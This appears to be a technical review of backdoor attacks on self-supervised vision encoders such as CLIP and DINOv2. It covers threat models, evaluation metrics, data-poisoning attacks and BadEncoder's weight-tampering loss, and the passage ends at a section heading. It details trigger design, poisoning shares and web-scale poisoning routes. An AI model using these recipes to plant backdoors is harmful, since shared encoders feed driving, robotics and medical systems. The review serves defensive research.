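# Backdoor attacks on self-supervised vision encoders and the difficulty of label-free, black-box test-time defence

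## Self-supervised encoders, backdoors and how both are measured

A self-supervised vision encoder is a neural network, trained on unlabelled images, that turns an image into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Other systems use this vector, called the image's representation, instead of the image itself. An attacker can plant a backdoor in the encoder so that it behaves normally on ordinary images but gives any image with a chosen pattern (the trigger) the representation of something else the attacker has chosen (the target). For example, the encoder might give every later system the representation of a banana for a photograph of a dog with a small coloured square in one corner.

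In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) planted such backdoors in publicly released encoders from Google and OpenAI. Many defences have followed, but most need labels, the training images, the network's weights, or a good guess at what the trigger looks like, and many users of an encoder don't have what these defences need. The hard case is defending an encoder at test time, while it is in use, with only the incoming image and the vector the encoder returns.

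### What an encoder learns

An encoder $f$ maps an image $x$ to a representation $z = f(x)$, which is a vector of numbers. The smallest version of DINOv2, a widely used public encoder from Meta, outputs 384 numbers per image; larger networks output a thousand or more. The individual numbers mean little, and the important information is which images have representations near each other. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, $s(u,v) = \langle u,v\rangle / (\|u\|\,\|v\|)$, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

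Contrastive learning trains the encoder to place two altered versions of one image close together and versions of different images far apart. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a simple example of this approach. SimCLR makes two "views" of each image in a batch by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The encoder maps each view to a representation, and a small network called the projection head maps that representation to the vector used in the loss. After training, the developer discards the projection head and keeps the encoder.

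The loss is InfoNCE, which Erol, Evren and colleagues (2026), in *When Softmax Fails at the Top*, call the standard contrastive objective. For one view it reads

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(s(u, v_0)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{i=0}^{K} \exp\big(s(u, v_i)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $u$ is the vector of one view of an image, $v_0$ is the vector of the other view of the same image (the positive), and $v_1,\dots,v_K$ are the vectors of views of other images (the negatives). The temperature $\tau > 0$ sets how sharply the loss separates high similarities from low ones. Training lowers the average of $\mathcal{L}$ over all views. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which named the loss, treats it as a classification problem in which the model picks the positive out of $K+1$ candidates.

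To see the effect of the temperature, suppose the positive has similarity 0.9 and there are two negatives, each with similarity 0.1. At $\tau = 0.5$ the fraction is 0.71 and the loss is 0.34, so pulling the positive pair closer can still reduce the loss appreciably. At $\tau = 0.1$ the fraction exceeds 0.999 and the loss is almost zero. Real training uses many more negatives. For example, a SimCLR batch of 8,192 images provides 16,382 negatives for each positive pair.

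Lowering the InfoNCE loss $\mathcal{L}$ also raises a lower bound on the mutual information $I$ between the two views, or how much one view reveals about the other, since $I \ge \log(K+1) - \mathcal{L}$. The loss doesn't depend on object categories, so the encoder can use anything the two views share, whether or not a person would call it the content of the picture. Chen and colleagues found that when cropping is the only augmentation, two crops of one photograph tend to have similar colours, and a colour histogram is enough to tell images apart. They conjectured that networks would use this shortcut instead of learning shapes and objects, which is why they added colour distortion. A trigger that survives cropping and colour distortion can serve as a similar shortcut.

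Other encoders come from different training recipes:

- CLIP, from OpenAI, applies the contrastive idea to images and their captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together so that, in a batch of $N$ pairs, the $N$ true pairings score high and the $N^2 - N$ false ones score low.
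- In DINO-style training a student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's output for the same image. Centring and sharpening the teacher's output, as *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) explains, keeps the networks from collapsing to one constant answer.
- A masked autoencoder hides patches of an image and learns to fill them in.

### From representation to classifier

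To sort images into classes, a user adds a small model $g$, called a downstream classifier, on top of the encoder, giving the full system $h(x) = g(f(x))$. In the most common test, the linear probe, $g$ is a single linear layer. The user keeps the encoder's weights fixed ("frozen"), runs some labelled images through it, and fits the layer to the resulting vectors. SimCLR reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching a ResNet-50 trained entirely with labels.

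CLIP can classify images without any labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a stop sign", and the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector. An incoming image is assigned to the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image's representation. The user has no training step in which to notice anything odd, and the predictions depend on the encoder's geometry even more directly than a probe's do.

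### One encoder under many systems

Encoders are economical because they can be reused. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) presents a single frozen encoder that serves for classification, object detection, segmentation and depth estimation, and Meta released it in a range of sizes. Others have applied encoders of this family to tasks where errors can cause harm. *Revisiting Birds Eye View Perception Models with Frozen Foundation Models* (2025) uses a frozen DINOv2 to build the overhead map that a driving system steers by. *DINOv3-Diffusion Policy* (2025) tests DINOv3 as the vision encoder for a robot controller, and *UltraBench 2* (2026) tests it on medical ultrasound.

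A backdoor in a shared encoder therefore reaches every system built on it, including those whose builders handled their own data correctly. The review *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) describes such backdoors as persisting across downstream tasks and through fine-tuning. The harm varies between systems. If the attacker's target looks like a stop sign, the attacker can make a traffic-sign classifier label triggered images as stop signs, while a classifier of food photographs will only mislabel them in a way the attacker didn't plan.

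Users can seldom check what an encoder was trained on, partly because the datasets are so large. The builders of DINOv3 selected 1.689 billion training images from about 17 billion public Instagram images. For CLIP, Radford and colleagues gathered 400 million image-text pairs from the open internet by searching for 500,000 query terms. Few organisations can afford to repeat such training, so most users rely on third-party encoders of uncertain origin (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *BackdoorIDS*). Some users cannot inspect the encoder either, because the provider keeps it on its own servers and sells only the vectors through an interface.

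### What counts as a backdoor

Let $f$ be a clean encoder, $\tilde f$ the backdoored one, and $x \oplus e$ the image $x$ with the trigger $e$ added. Let $x_t$ be an image of the target. The attacker wants two things:

$$\tilde f(x) \approx f(x) \ \text{ for clean } x, \qquad \tilde f(x \oplus e) \approx \tilde f(x_t) \ \text{ for any } x.$$

The left-hand condition keeps the backdoor hidden, since the encoder behaves as expected on every ordinary test. The right-hand condition makes the backdoor useful to the attacker, since a downstream classifier will treat any triggered image as it treats the target. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same threat model, in which the triggered image falls in the target class's cluster of representations.

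The left-hand condition can be taken literally only when the attacker starts from a finished clean encoder and alters it. If the attacker has poisoned the training data, there is no clean encoder to compare against, and "near-normal" can only mean that classifiers built on the encoder are about as accurate as one would expect. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) instead defines the backdoor for a whole classifier $h$, by $h(x) = y$ on a clean image $x$ of class $y$ and $h(x^\star) = t$ on a triggered image $x^\star$, where $t$ is the target class. An encoder has no $y$ or $t$, so its backdoor is defined by distances between vectors and produces a wrong label only when somebody adds $g$.

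### Two routes in

*Data poisoning* means adding crafted images to the developer's training data. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the poisoner knows the developer will use self-supervised learning but knows nothing else about the training. *Training manipulation* means controlling the training process or altering the finished weights. Jia and colleagues consider two attackers of this kind, a dishonest provider and a third party who downloads a clean encoder, alters it and republishes it, for example on GitHub.

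An attacker who tampers with a trained encoder and republishes it has far more control over the result than one who poisons the training images, but has to persuade people to use an encoder from an untrusted source. A poisoner doesn't need to, because an honest and reputable developer may collect the poisoned images unknowingly. Checking that a download comes from its supposed author therefore protects against republished encoders but not poisoned ones. Federated learning, in which several organisations train one encoder jointly without pooling their data, allows both kinds of tampering, since a malicious participant can alter its own data and the updates it sends to the others.

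### What the defender can reach

Defences differ above all in what they require the defender to have.

- *The training data.* The defender can search it for poisoned images, remove them and train again. In practice this defender is the developer.
- *The weights.* Anyone who downloads an encoder can compute gradients through it, try to reconstruct a trigger, or retrain the network to weaken a backdoor.
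- *Labelled task data.* A downstream user has some for the task at hand, and can watch how predicted classes change when the input changes.
- *A set of clean images.* These need no labels, and they show what normal representations look like. Huang and colleagues warn that the detectors that rely on them are highly sensitive to how closely the images resemble the encoder's own training data.
- *Queries only.* The defender sends an image and receives a vector.

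A defender can have one kind of access without another. Someone who downloads DINOv3 has the weights but no practical way to audit the training data, while a customer of a commercial interface may have plenty of labelled images but no weights. "Black-box" means that the defender can query the encoder but has neither its weights nor its training data. Black-box defenders still differ in what else they can use. The defender in *DEFUSE* may use public image generators, other public encoders and large image collections from the web, whereas the defender in *BackdoorIDS* has only the suspect encoder and the single image being tested.

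### Measuring attack and defence

In a hypothetical example, a user has built a ten-class classifier on a backdoored encoder whose target class is "banana". The test set holds 1,000 clean images and 100 triggered ones, and none of the triggered images shows a banana.

With no defence, the classifier labels 760 of the clean images correctly, so clean accuracy (CA) is 76%. It labels 92 of the triggered images "banana", so the attack success rate (ASR) is 92%. It assigns another 5 triggered images to their true class, so poisoned accuracy (PA) is 5%, and the last 3 to some other wrong class.

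Now the user installs a detector, which flags 90 of the 100 triggered images and 200 of the 1,000 clean ones. Its true positive rate (TPR, also known as recall) is 90/100 = 90%, and its false positive rate (FPR) is 200/1,000 = 20%. Accuracy depends on how flagged images are counted. Huang and colleagues count every flagged image, clean or triggered, as a classification failure. If the classifier had been getting 140 of the 200 flagged clean images right, CA drops to 620/1,000 = 62%. If it classifies 6 of the 10 unflagged triggered images as "banana", ASR is 6/100 = 6%.

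A purifier tries to repair the image or its representation, rather than flag it, so that the classifier can still give the right answer. Suppose that after purification the classifier gets 750 clean images right, and classifies 4 triggered images as "banana" and 60 as their true class.

| | No defence | Detector | Purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA | 76% | 62% | 75% |
| ASR | 92% | 6% | 4% |
| PA | 5% | 3% | 60% |
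| TPR | – | 90% | – |
| FPR | – | 20% | – |

PA completely separates the two defences, which ASR alone hardly distinguishes. PA can also be used to identify a bad purifier. A purifier that replaced every suspicious representation with random noise would lower ASR substantially, but PA would stay near zero.

TPR and FPR depend on the threshold above which the detector raises an alarm. AUROC, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR, does not depend on any single threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. The example has 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 such pairs. If the triggered image scores higher in 93,000 of them, AUROC is 0.93. Random guessing gives 0.5. Using the detector still requires a threshold, and a defender who has never seen the trigger must choose it without any triggered images to test it on.

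Precision, the share of flagged images that really carry a trigger, depends heavily on how common triggers are. In the example it is 90/290, or 31%. If the same detector screened a million images, of which 1,000 carried the trigger, it would flag 900 of those and 199,800 clean images, so its precision would fall below 0.5%. Triggers are much more common than this in test sets. Huang and colleagues put triggers in 5% of their test images. In the main comparison in *DEFUSE*, the weakest detectors have a precision of about 50%, which is what guessing yields when half the images are triggered, though Chen and colleagues also ran a harder test with 1% of the data poisoned. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, also depends on how common triggers are.

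Papers also differ in what they call "clean accuracy" (CA). Jia and colleagues use the term for the accuracy of a classifier built on the clean encoder, and use "backdoored accuracy" for the accuracy on clean images of a classifier built on the backdoored encoder. Later papers mostly call the second measure CA. In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen and colleagues measure accuracy by zero-shot classification for image-text encoders and by linear probe for the rest, so CAs from the two groups are hard to compare. A high ASR can also occur without a backdoor. When Jia and colleagues added their trigger to house-number photographs from the SVHN dataset, a classifier built on a clean encoder still assigned 37.53% of them to the target class, the digit one, which is the most common digit in that dataset.

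## Planting a backdoor by poisoning unlabelled images

In supervised learning, an attacker can paste a trigger on pictures of dogs and label them "banana", so the classifier learns to associate the trigger with bananas. Self-supervised training uses no labels, so the attacker has to connect the trigger with the target through the images alone. This is possible because contrastive training gives similar representations to things that appear together in one image.

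### How training binds a trigger to a target

*Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar et al., 2021) introduced the basic attack, SSL-Backdoor. The attacker pastes a small coloured patch at random positions on images of a target class, such as bananas, and publishes them where a developer is likely to collect them. Training aligns two random views of each image, and both views of a poisoned image often contain the patch and part of a banana. The patch is easy for the encoder to detect because it looks nearly the same every time, and it appears only with bananas, so the encoder learns to treat it as a feature of bananas. A classifier built on the encoder then labels pictures containing the patch as bananas, even if the classifier itself was trained only on clean images.

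The pull comes from the numerator of the InfoNCE loss, $\exp(s(u,v_0)/\tau)$, which grows as the two views of an image become more similar. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, analyse it with a simplified model, in which the representation of a triggered image is a mixture of the representations of the image $x$ and the trigger $e$:

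$$f(x \oplus e) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\, f(e)$$

Here $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the trigger's share of the mixture. If $x'$ and $e'$ are the image and the trigger as they appear in the second view, the similarity of the two views is

$$(1-\alpha)^2 \langle f(x), f(x')\rangle + \alpha^2 \langle f(e), f(e')\rangle + \alpha(1-\alpha)\big[\langle f(x), f(e')\rangle + \langle f(e), f(x')\rangle\big]$$

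Training can raise the first term by making the encoder recognise bananas consistently, and the second by making it recognise the trigger consistently. Training can raise the third only by moving the trigger's representation towards the banana's.

Suppose that $\alpha = 0.3$ and that the banana and the trigger each have similarity 0.9 with themselves across the two views. If the trigger and the banana are unrelated (similarity 0), the sum is 0.52. If their similarity rises to 0.8, the sum is 0.86. The cosine similarity of the views rises less, from 0.90 to 0.94, because it also divides by the lengths of the vectors.

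Training links the trigger to the object much more strongly when the two crops of an image separate them. If one crop shows only the trigger patch and the other only a banana, training can make the crops' representations more similar only by bringing those of the patch and the banana closer together. Several later attacks arrange their images so that this separation happens often.

The denominator of the contrastive loss pushes different images apart during training, including poisoned images that share the trigger. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* that this weakens the link between a fixed trigger and its target.

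Saha and colleagues tested SSL-Backdoor on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and about 130,000 training images. They put the patch on about 650 images, half of the target class and 0.5% of the whole set, and trained small ResNet-18 encoders. They reported false positives, the number of triggered validation images from other classes that a linear probe assigned to the target, rather than ASR. Averaged over ten targets, false positives rose from 23 to 461 for the contrastive method MoCo v2, from 15 to 1,442 for BYOL and from 13 to 830 for MSF. (BYOL and MSF also align views, but without the contrastive loss.) Out of 4,950 images, the higher counts correspond to ASRs of about 9%, 29% and 17%. ASR varied widely between targets. For BYOL, it was about 6% when the target was a vacuum cleaner and 74% when it was a gas mask. Accuracy on clean images did not fall.

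When Saha and colleagues allowed the trigger into only one view of each poisoned image, MoCo v2's false positives fell from 461 to 52. This is evidence against the idea that the attack works because cropping sometimes leaves the trigger in only one view, so that training matches a banana with a patch to a banana without one. Both views still showed the target object, so the encoder could match them by ignoring the trigger. It cannot do this when the trigger and the target object are in separate crops, which is why separating them can still help the attack.

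### Encoders that don't align views

If aligning views plants the backdoor, encoders trained in other ways should resist it. Saha and colleagues tested two older methods. Jigsaw learns to put the pieces of an image in order, and RotNet learns to predict the angle of a rotated image. Under attack, both had around 60 false positives, slightly more than without the attack. But these encoders were poor, with linear-probe accuracies of about 20%, against 50–60% for the methods that align views. They learned little about objects, so they may have learned little about the trigger as well.

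The masked autoencoder is a better test because its accuracy was 64%. Its false positives rose from 13 to 82, an ASR of less than 2%. The low ASR is hard to attribute to one cause, because this encoder differed from the others in several ways. It was a larger network of a different type (ViT-B), and Saha and colleagues fine-tuned all of it on labelled images, whereas they kept the other encoders frozen. They name the fine-tuning as a possible reason for the low ASR.

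When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a whole contrastive encoder on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, instead of training only the classifier, their attack's success rate fell from 86% to 72%. This drop is much smaller than the gap Saha and colleagues found, which suggests that fine-tuning doesn't explain the whole gap, though the two studies used different triggers, networks and data. Later work on stronger poisoning attacks (CorruptEncoder, CTRL, BLTO and Noisy Alignment) concentrated on encoders that align views, or images with captions, and neither confirms nor contradicts the apparent advantage of masked autoencoders.

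### Captions as a substitute for labels

In image-text training, an attacker can use captions almost like labels. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked CLIP by putting a trigger on various images and pairing each with a caption that mentions the target. Training then moves the embeddings of the triggered images towards those of the captions. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) likens this to changing labels in supervised learning and treats poisoning with images alone as the harder problem.

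Unlike label-flipping, this attack can fail by changing the wrong encoder. Training can match an image with its caption by changing either the image encoder or the text encoder, but only a change to the image encoder plants the backdoor. Carlini and Terzis therefore paired the trigger with many different captions, so that changing the trigger's representation is easier than changing those of all the captions.

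Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million image-text pairs from the web. Poisoning 300 pairs, or 0.01%, gave an attack success rate of about 50% in zero-shot classification. Two triggered images typically had a similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for two ordinary images. Some encoders misclassified triggered images in zero-shot use but not under a linear probe, a difference they did not explain. A user who tests an encoder in only one of these ways can therefore miss a backdoor that affects the other.

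Carlini and Terzis's backdoor attack poisoned 0.01% of the training data, but some later papers give other figures. Kuniyilh and Machacy give the share as less than 0.1%, which is true but ten times higher than necessary. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, write that corrupting one millionth of the data can be enough to make a model misclassify a triggered image. That figure (three images in 3 million) comes from a different Carlini and Terzis experiment, in which the attacker picks one particular image in advance and uses no trigger. That attack succeeded about 40% of the time.

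The 50% figure also depends on the target. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) repeated the attack in *CorruptEncoder*, poisoning 0.1% of half a million pairs from Conceptual Captions. ASR was 94% for street signs and 96% for ski masks, but almost zero for Rottweilers, Komondors (another dog breed) and lorikeets. Few captions in the dataset name these animals, so the text encoder never learned to connect the names with pictures of them, and moving triggered images towards the names did not make the attack work. When Zhang and colleagues added pairs that showed the animal with its name, ASR rose to between 57% and 89%.

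### Putting the trigger and the target in separate crops

When images have no captions, the attacker can use cropping to pair them. In *PoisonedEncoder*, Liu, Jia and Gong (2022) joined two pictures into one, side by side or one above the other, so that training would often take one crop from each and learn to represent them alike. Their attack has no trigger. It makes a downstream classifier assign the target class to clean images that the attacker chose beforehand.

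Liu and colleagues describe the attacker's task as two nested optimisation problems. The attacker chooses poisoned images that maximise the similarity between the chosen image and the target class, but this similarity depends on an encoder trained on those poisoned images. Solving both problems exactly would require knowledge of the developer's data and training. With joined pictures, the developer's own training approximately solves the attacker's problem.

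The attack was tested on ResNet-18 encoders trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 or the 100,000-image Tiny-ImageNet, with 1% of the images poisoned. It succeeded in 40% to 100% of trials, depending on the downstream task. In one setting, the average similarity between the chosen image and images of the target class rose from 0.18 to 0.69. But when the target was "dog", only 11% of trials succeeded. The downstream classifier recognised only about half of real dogs, so resembling a dog was often not enough to get that label.

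CorruptEncoder applies the same principle to a trigger. Zhang and colleagues cut the target object out of its photograph and placed it, along with the trigger, on an unrelated background. Cutting it out matters because the encoder might otherwise connect the trigger with the object's surroundings, which recur whenever the attacker reuses a photograph. They then worked out which layouts make it most likely that one crop shows only the object and the other only the trigger. For crops whose size $s$ ranges up to $S$, they maximise

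$$p = \frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

where $p_1(s)$ is the probability that a crop lies entirely within the object, and $p_2(s)$ is the probability that a crop contains the whole trigger and none of the object.

CorruptEncoder reached attack success rates between 72% and 96% on four downstream tasks with 0.5% of ImageNet-100 poisoned and only three pictures of the target. The encoders were ResNet-18s trained with MoCo v2. Switching off random cropping during training cut the success rate on one of these tasks from 90% to 2%, which is good evidence that the attack depends on cropping, but it also cut accuracy from 61% to about 31%.

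Like PoisonedEncoder, the attack needs a downstream classifier that recognises the attacker's reference pictures. An improved version, CorruptEncoder+, adds images that tie these pictures to others of the same class. On a pet-breed task, this raised the attack success rate from 72% to 94%.

Noisy Alignment, the attack by Chen and colleagues, deals with a different weakness. A picture of a panda with a trigger still contains a panda, and the panda's features can outweigh the trigger's. Let $v$ be the representation of the triggered picture and $u$ the representation of a target image, scaled to length 1. Then

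$$v = \langle v,u\rangle\, u + v_\perp$$

where $v_\perp$ is the part of $v$ that has nothing to do with the target, such as the panda. Cosine similarity with $u$ rises when the first part grows or when $v_\perp$ shrinks. Chen and colleagues argue that earlier poisoning attacks only increase the first part, while attackers who control training also shrink the second.

They imitate this by putting the trigger on pictures from outside the target class and joining each to a picture of the target. If the target is a banana, one crop may show a panda with the trigger while the other shows a banana. To match the two, the encoder has to ignore the panda when the trigger is present. With 0.5% of ImageNet-100 poisoned and ResNet-18 encoders, ASR was 65% with SimCLR, 71% with BYOL, 85% with MoCo v2 and 97% with SimSiam, a method similar to BYOL. BadEncoder, which changes the encoder directly, reached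 an ASR of 94–98% in the same tests, so poisoning the data was about as effective as changing the encoder with SimSiam, but not with SimCLR or BYOL.

### Triggers that survive augmentation

Cropping can also remove a trigger. When Li and colleagues fixed SSL-Backdoor's patch in one corner of every image, the attack success rate fell to chance. Their own attack, CTRL, strengthens certain frequencies to create a repeating colour pattern across the whole image. People can hardly see the pattern, and almost any crop contains some of it.

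CTRL poisoned 1% of the training data. With ResNet-18 encoders, ASR ranged from 62% to 85% on CIFAR-10 and from 20% to 39% on ImageNet-100. The ASR of at least 99% reported in the paper's abstract requires a stronger trigger at test time. Making the test-time pattern five times as strong, without changing the poisoned training images, raised ASR on CIFAR-10 from 36% to 99%. The attacker can therefore keep the training images inconspicuous and use a more visible trigger later, so a defender who finds the poisoned images still doesn't know exactly what the trigger will look like.

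The backdoor also affected tasks that the attacker had not prepared for. Li and colleagues trained an encoder on poisoned CIFAR-100 images and used it to classify CIFAR-10, which has different classes. The classifier was right on 56% of clean images but only 21% of triggered ones. When the new task lacked the target class "truck", triggered images tended to be classified as something similar, such as "bus" or "pickup truck".

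CTRL is vulnerable to Gaussian blur. Li and colleagues left blur out of their training augmentations, though SimCLR's standard recipe includes it. When Sun and colleagues added it, CTRL's attack success rate on ImageNet-100 dropped from 36% to 1%.

Sun and colleagues' attack, BLTO, replaces the fixed pattern with a small network $g_\psi$ that makes a different faint trigger for each image. They train it to solve

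$$\max_\psi\; \mathbb{E}\big[s\big(f_\theta(t_1(g_\psi(x))),\, f_\theta(t_2(x_r))\big)\big] \quad \text{where } \theta \text{ minimises the training loss on the poisoned data}$$

Here $x$ is any image, $x_r$ is an image of the target, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are random augmentations. This is the same kind of nested problem that Liu and colleagues faced, but Sun and colleagues approach it by simulation, training a stand-in encoder on poisoned data and repeatedly adjusting the trigger so that it works despite the augmentations and the spreading-out effect of the denominator.

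When 1% of ImageNet-100 was poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 96% and 99.8% for ResNet-34 encoders trained with SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam, even though the stand-in encoder was trained only with SimSiam. Adding blur made no difference.

Chen and colleagues dispute how much of BLTO's effect is a backdoor. They found that even classifiers built on clean encoders assigned its triggered CIFAR-10 images to the target 80–90% of the time, because the trigger looks like the target. Sun and colleagues also describe a trigger that resembles its target, with tentacle-like patterns for "nautilus", but they report an ASR of only about 10% for encoders without a backdoor, which is chance on CIFAR-10. The disagreement matters for defence because a trigger that fools clean encoders may also fool a second encoder that the defender uses as a check.

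### How consistent the results are

The next table compares the original results with later tests of the same attacks. All the later tests used ImageNet-100 except the test of Carlini and Terzis's attack.

| Attack | Data poisoned | Encoder | ASR in the original paper | ASR in later tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | 0.01% of Conceptual Captions | ResNet-50 (CLIP) | about 50% | 0–96% (Zhang and colleagues) |
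| SSL-Backdoor | 0.5% of ImageNet-100 | ResNet-18 | 9–29% | 6–10% (Li and colleagues); 6% (Zhang and colleagues); 6–14% (Sun and colleagues); 34–70% (Chen and colleagues) |
| PoisonedEncoder | 1% of CIFAR-10 or Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 40–100%, without a trigger | with a trigger: 1% (Li and colleagues); 77% (Zhang and colleagues) |
| CorruptEncoder | 0.5% of ImageNet-100 | ResNet-18 | 72–96% | 20–55%, for CorruptEncoder+ (Chen and colleagues) |
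| CTRL | 1% of ImageNet-100 | ResNet-18 | 20–39% | 29% (Zhang and colleagues); 36–47% (Sun and colleagues); 0–5% (Chen and colleagues) |
| BLTO | 1% of ImageNet-100 | ResNet-34 | 96–99.8% | 32–78% (Chen and colleagues) |
| Noisy Alignment | 0.5% of ImageNet-100 | ResNet-18 | 65–97% | – |

Results for the same attack vary widely between papers. SSL-Backdoor's ASR ranges from 6% to 70%, and Chen and colleagues found it far more effective than CorruptEncoder+ on BYOL, whereas Zhang and colleagues found it much weaker than CorruptEncoder. The tests differed in image size, patch size, augmentations, training method and the share of data poisoned, and nobody has separated these effects. Every new attack also did best, or nearly so, in its inventors' own comparison. Poisoning can work well under some conditions, but these results don't support a firm ranking of the attacks.

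These results also don't show that self-supervised training is safer than supervised training. Chen and colleagues trained supervised classifiers on SSL-Backdoor's poisoned images and got an attack success rate of 25% on ImageNet-100, lower than for any of their self-supervised encoders. On CIFAR-10, the supervised classifier had the higher rate, at 81% compared with 40–69% for the encoders.

### Poisoning at the scale of the web

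All of these attacks assume that the attacker can get images into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) presents two ways to guarantee this and examines them on ten popular datasets. Both work because publishers of many large datasets, for reasons of cost, privacy and law, don't release them as fixed, self-contained files, so the content a developer gets can differ from what the publisher originally collected. One of the attacks, frontrunning, exploits the timing of the snapshots from which publishers build a dataset.

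The researchers knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time. They supplied patches that let the most popular download tool check the integrity of files, and proposed taking snapshots in random order or holding back new content until moderators can correct it. An integrity check can detect only changes made after the publisher listed an image, so it misses images that were malicious from the start.

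It is less clear how many images an attacker would need, because this depends on whether the share of poisoned data or the absolute number matters more. Poisoning 0.01% of CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs would take 40,000 pairs, and poisoning 0.5% of the 1.689 billion images behind DINOv3 would take more than 8 million images. But when Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned pairs at 300 and varied the dataset from 50,000 to 3 million pairs, the attack worked equally well at every size. With only 75 poisoned pairs, it weakened once the dataset grew beyond about a million. This suggests that a large enough absolute number may work regardless of dataset size, at least for image-text data, though 3 million pairs is less than 1% of what CLIP used.

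There is less large-scale evidence for images alone. Saha and colleagues tested SSL-Backdoor on the full ImageNet, with about 1.3 million images, by poisoning every training image of Rottweilers (0.1% of the data). False positives rose from 52 to 1,013, only about 2% of the validation images. Many other triggered images were classified as other dog breeds, so the 2% understates the attack's effect. Liu and colleagues did better on the same dataset, succeeding in 70% of trials, but their attack affects only images chosen in advance.

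An attacker's images also have to survive data selection. DINOv3 kept only about a tenth of its initial images, so an attacker would have to publish many more poisoned images than the attack needs in the training set, or make ones that the selection favours. Carlini and Terzis point out, however, that the automatic cleaning of web datasets is designed to remove duplicates and obvious noise, not to stop an attacker.

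## Planting a backdoor by changing the encoder itself

An attacker who has a trained encoder's weights can train it further to add a backdoor, and then publish it. This usually gives a higher attack success rate than poisoning, but the extra training leaves traces that defenders have learned to look for. Most attacks since BadEncoder try to remove one or more of these traces.

### BadEncoder

For BadEncoder, Jia and colleagues assume that the attacker has a clean encoder $f$, a collection of unlabelled images, and at least one picture of the target, called the reference image, which can come from the web. The attacker starts with a copy of $f$ and adjusts its weights to get an encoder $\tilde f$ that minimises $L_0 + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$, where

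$$L_0 = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[s(\tilde f(x \oplus e),\, \tilde f(x_t))\big]$$

$$L_1 = -\,s(\tilde f(x_t),\, f(x_t))$$

$$L_2 = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[s(\tilde f(x),\, f(x))\big]$$

Here $x$ is any of the unlabelled images, $x_t$ is the reference image, and the other symbols have the same meaning as before. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are normally 1.

Lowering $L_0$ gives triggered images the representation of the reference image. If the reference image shows a truck, an image of a dog with the trigger gets a truck's representation.

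$L_1$ keeps the reference image's representation where the clean encoder put it. Without this term, training could lower $L_0$ by moving the truck image's representation towards those of the triggered images, and they might meet at a point that no classifier would label as a truck.

$L_2$ keeps the representations of ordinary images unchanged, so classifiers built on the encoder stay accurate. At the start, $\tilde f$ and $f$ are identical, so $L_1$ and $L_2$ are already at their lowest values, and the attacker must lower $L_0$ without raising them much.

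Jia and colleagues tested the terms by removing them one at a time. They used a ResNet-18 encoder trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and a classifier for STL-10, another dataset with ten classes of objects. A classifier built on the clean encoder was 76.1% accurate.

| Term removed | CA | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 99.7% |
| $L_0$ (triggered images match the reference) | 76.5% | 9.5% |
| $L_1$ (the reference keeps its meaning) | 75.9% | 59.2% |
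| $L_2$ (clean images keep their representations) | 50.1% | 9.1% |

Removing $L_2$ ruins the attack as well as the accuracy, because the classifier becomes too poor to recognise the reference truck.

Across six combinations of training data and downstream task, the attack success rate was between 95% and 99.7%. Clean accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in most cases. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, it rose by about ten points, perhaps because the extra training gave the encoder better features for these cluttered images. A user who checks only that accuracy hasn't fallen would find nothing wrong.

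The attack depends heavily on the reference image. With three pictures of trucks, used one at a time, ASR was 99.7%, 11.6% and 0.2%. The downstream classifier recognised only the first truck, so triggered images that resembled the other two got some other label. An attacker who can't test the classifier can use several pictures at once. With all three trucks, ASR was 99.2%.

The choice of unlabelled images matters less. When Jia and colleagues used 10,000 food photographs, which have little in common with CIFAR-10, ASR was still 98% on STL-10, 93% on traffic signs and 85% on house numbers. One encoder can also hold several backdoors. When it held three, with a separate trigger and task for each, every attack succeeded at least 93% of the time.

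The same method worked on large public encoders. For Google's ImageNet encoder, the attackers used only 1% of the ImageNet training images, and ASR was at least 98.9% on all three tasks. They had no access to CLIP's training data, so they used CIFAR-10 images instead, and ASR was at least 99.3%.

Some of the zero-shot results for CLIP are less impressive than they look. Before the attack, the model classified only 12% of house numbers correctly and already assigned 54% of triggered images to the target. The STL-10 result is more informative, with ASR rising from 10% to almost 100% while accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.8%.

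### Spreading out the triggered images

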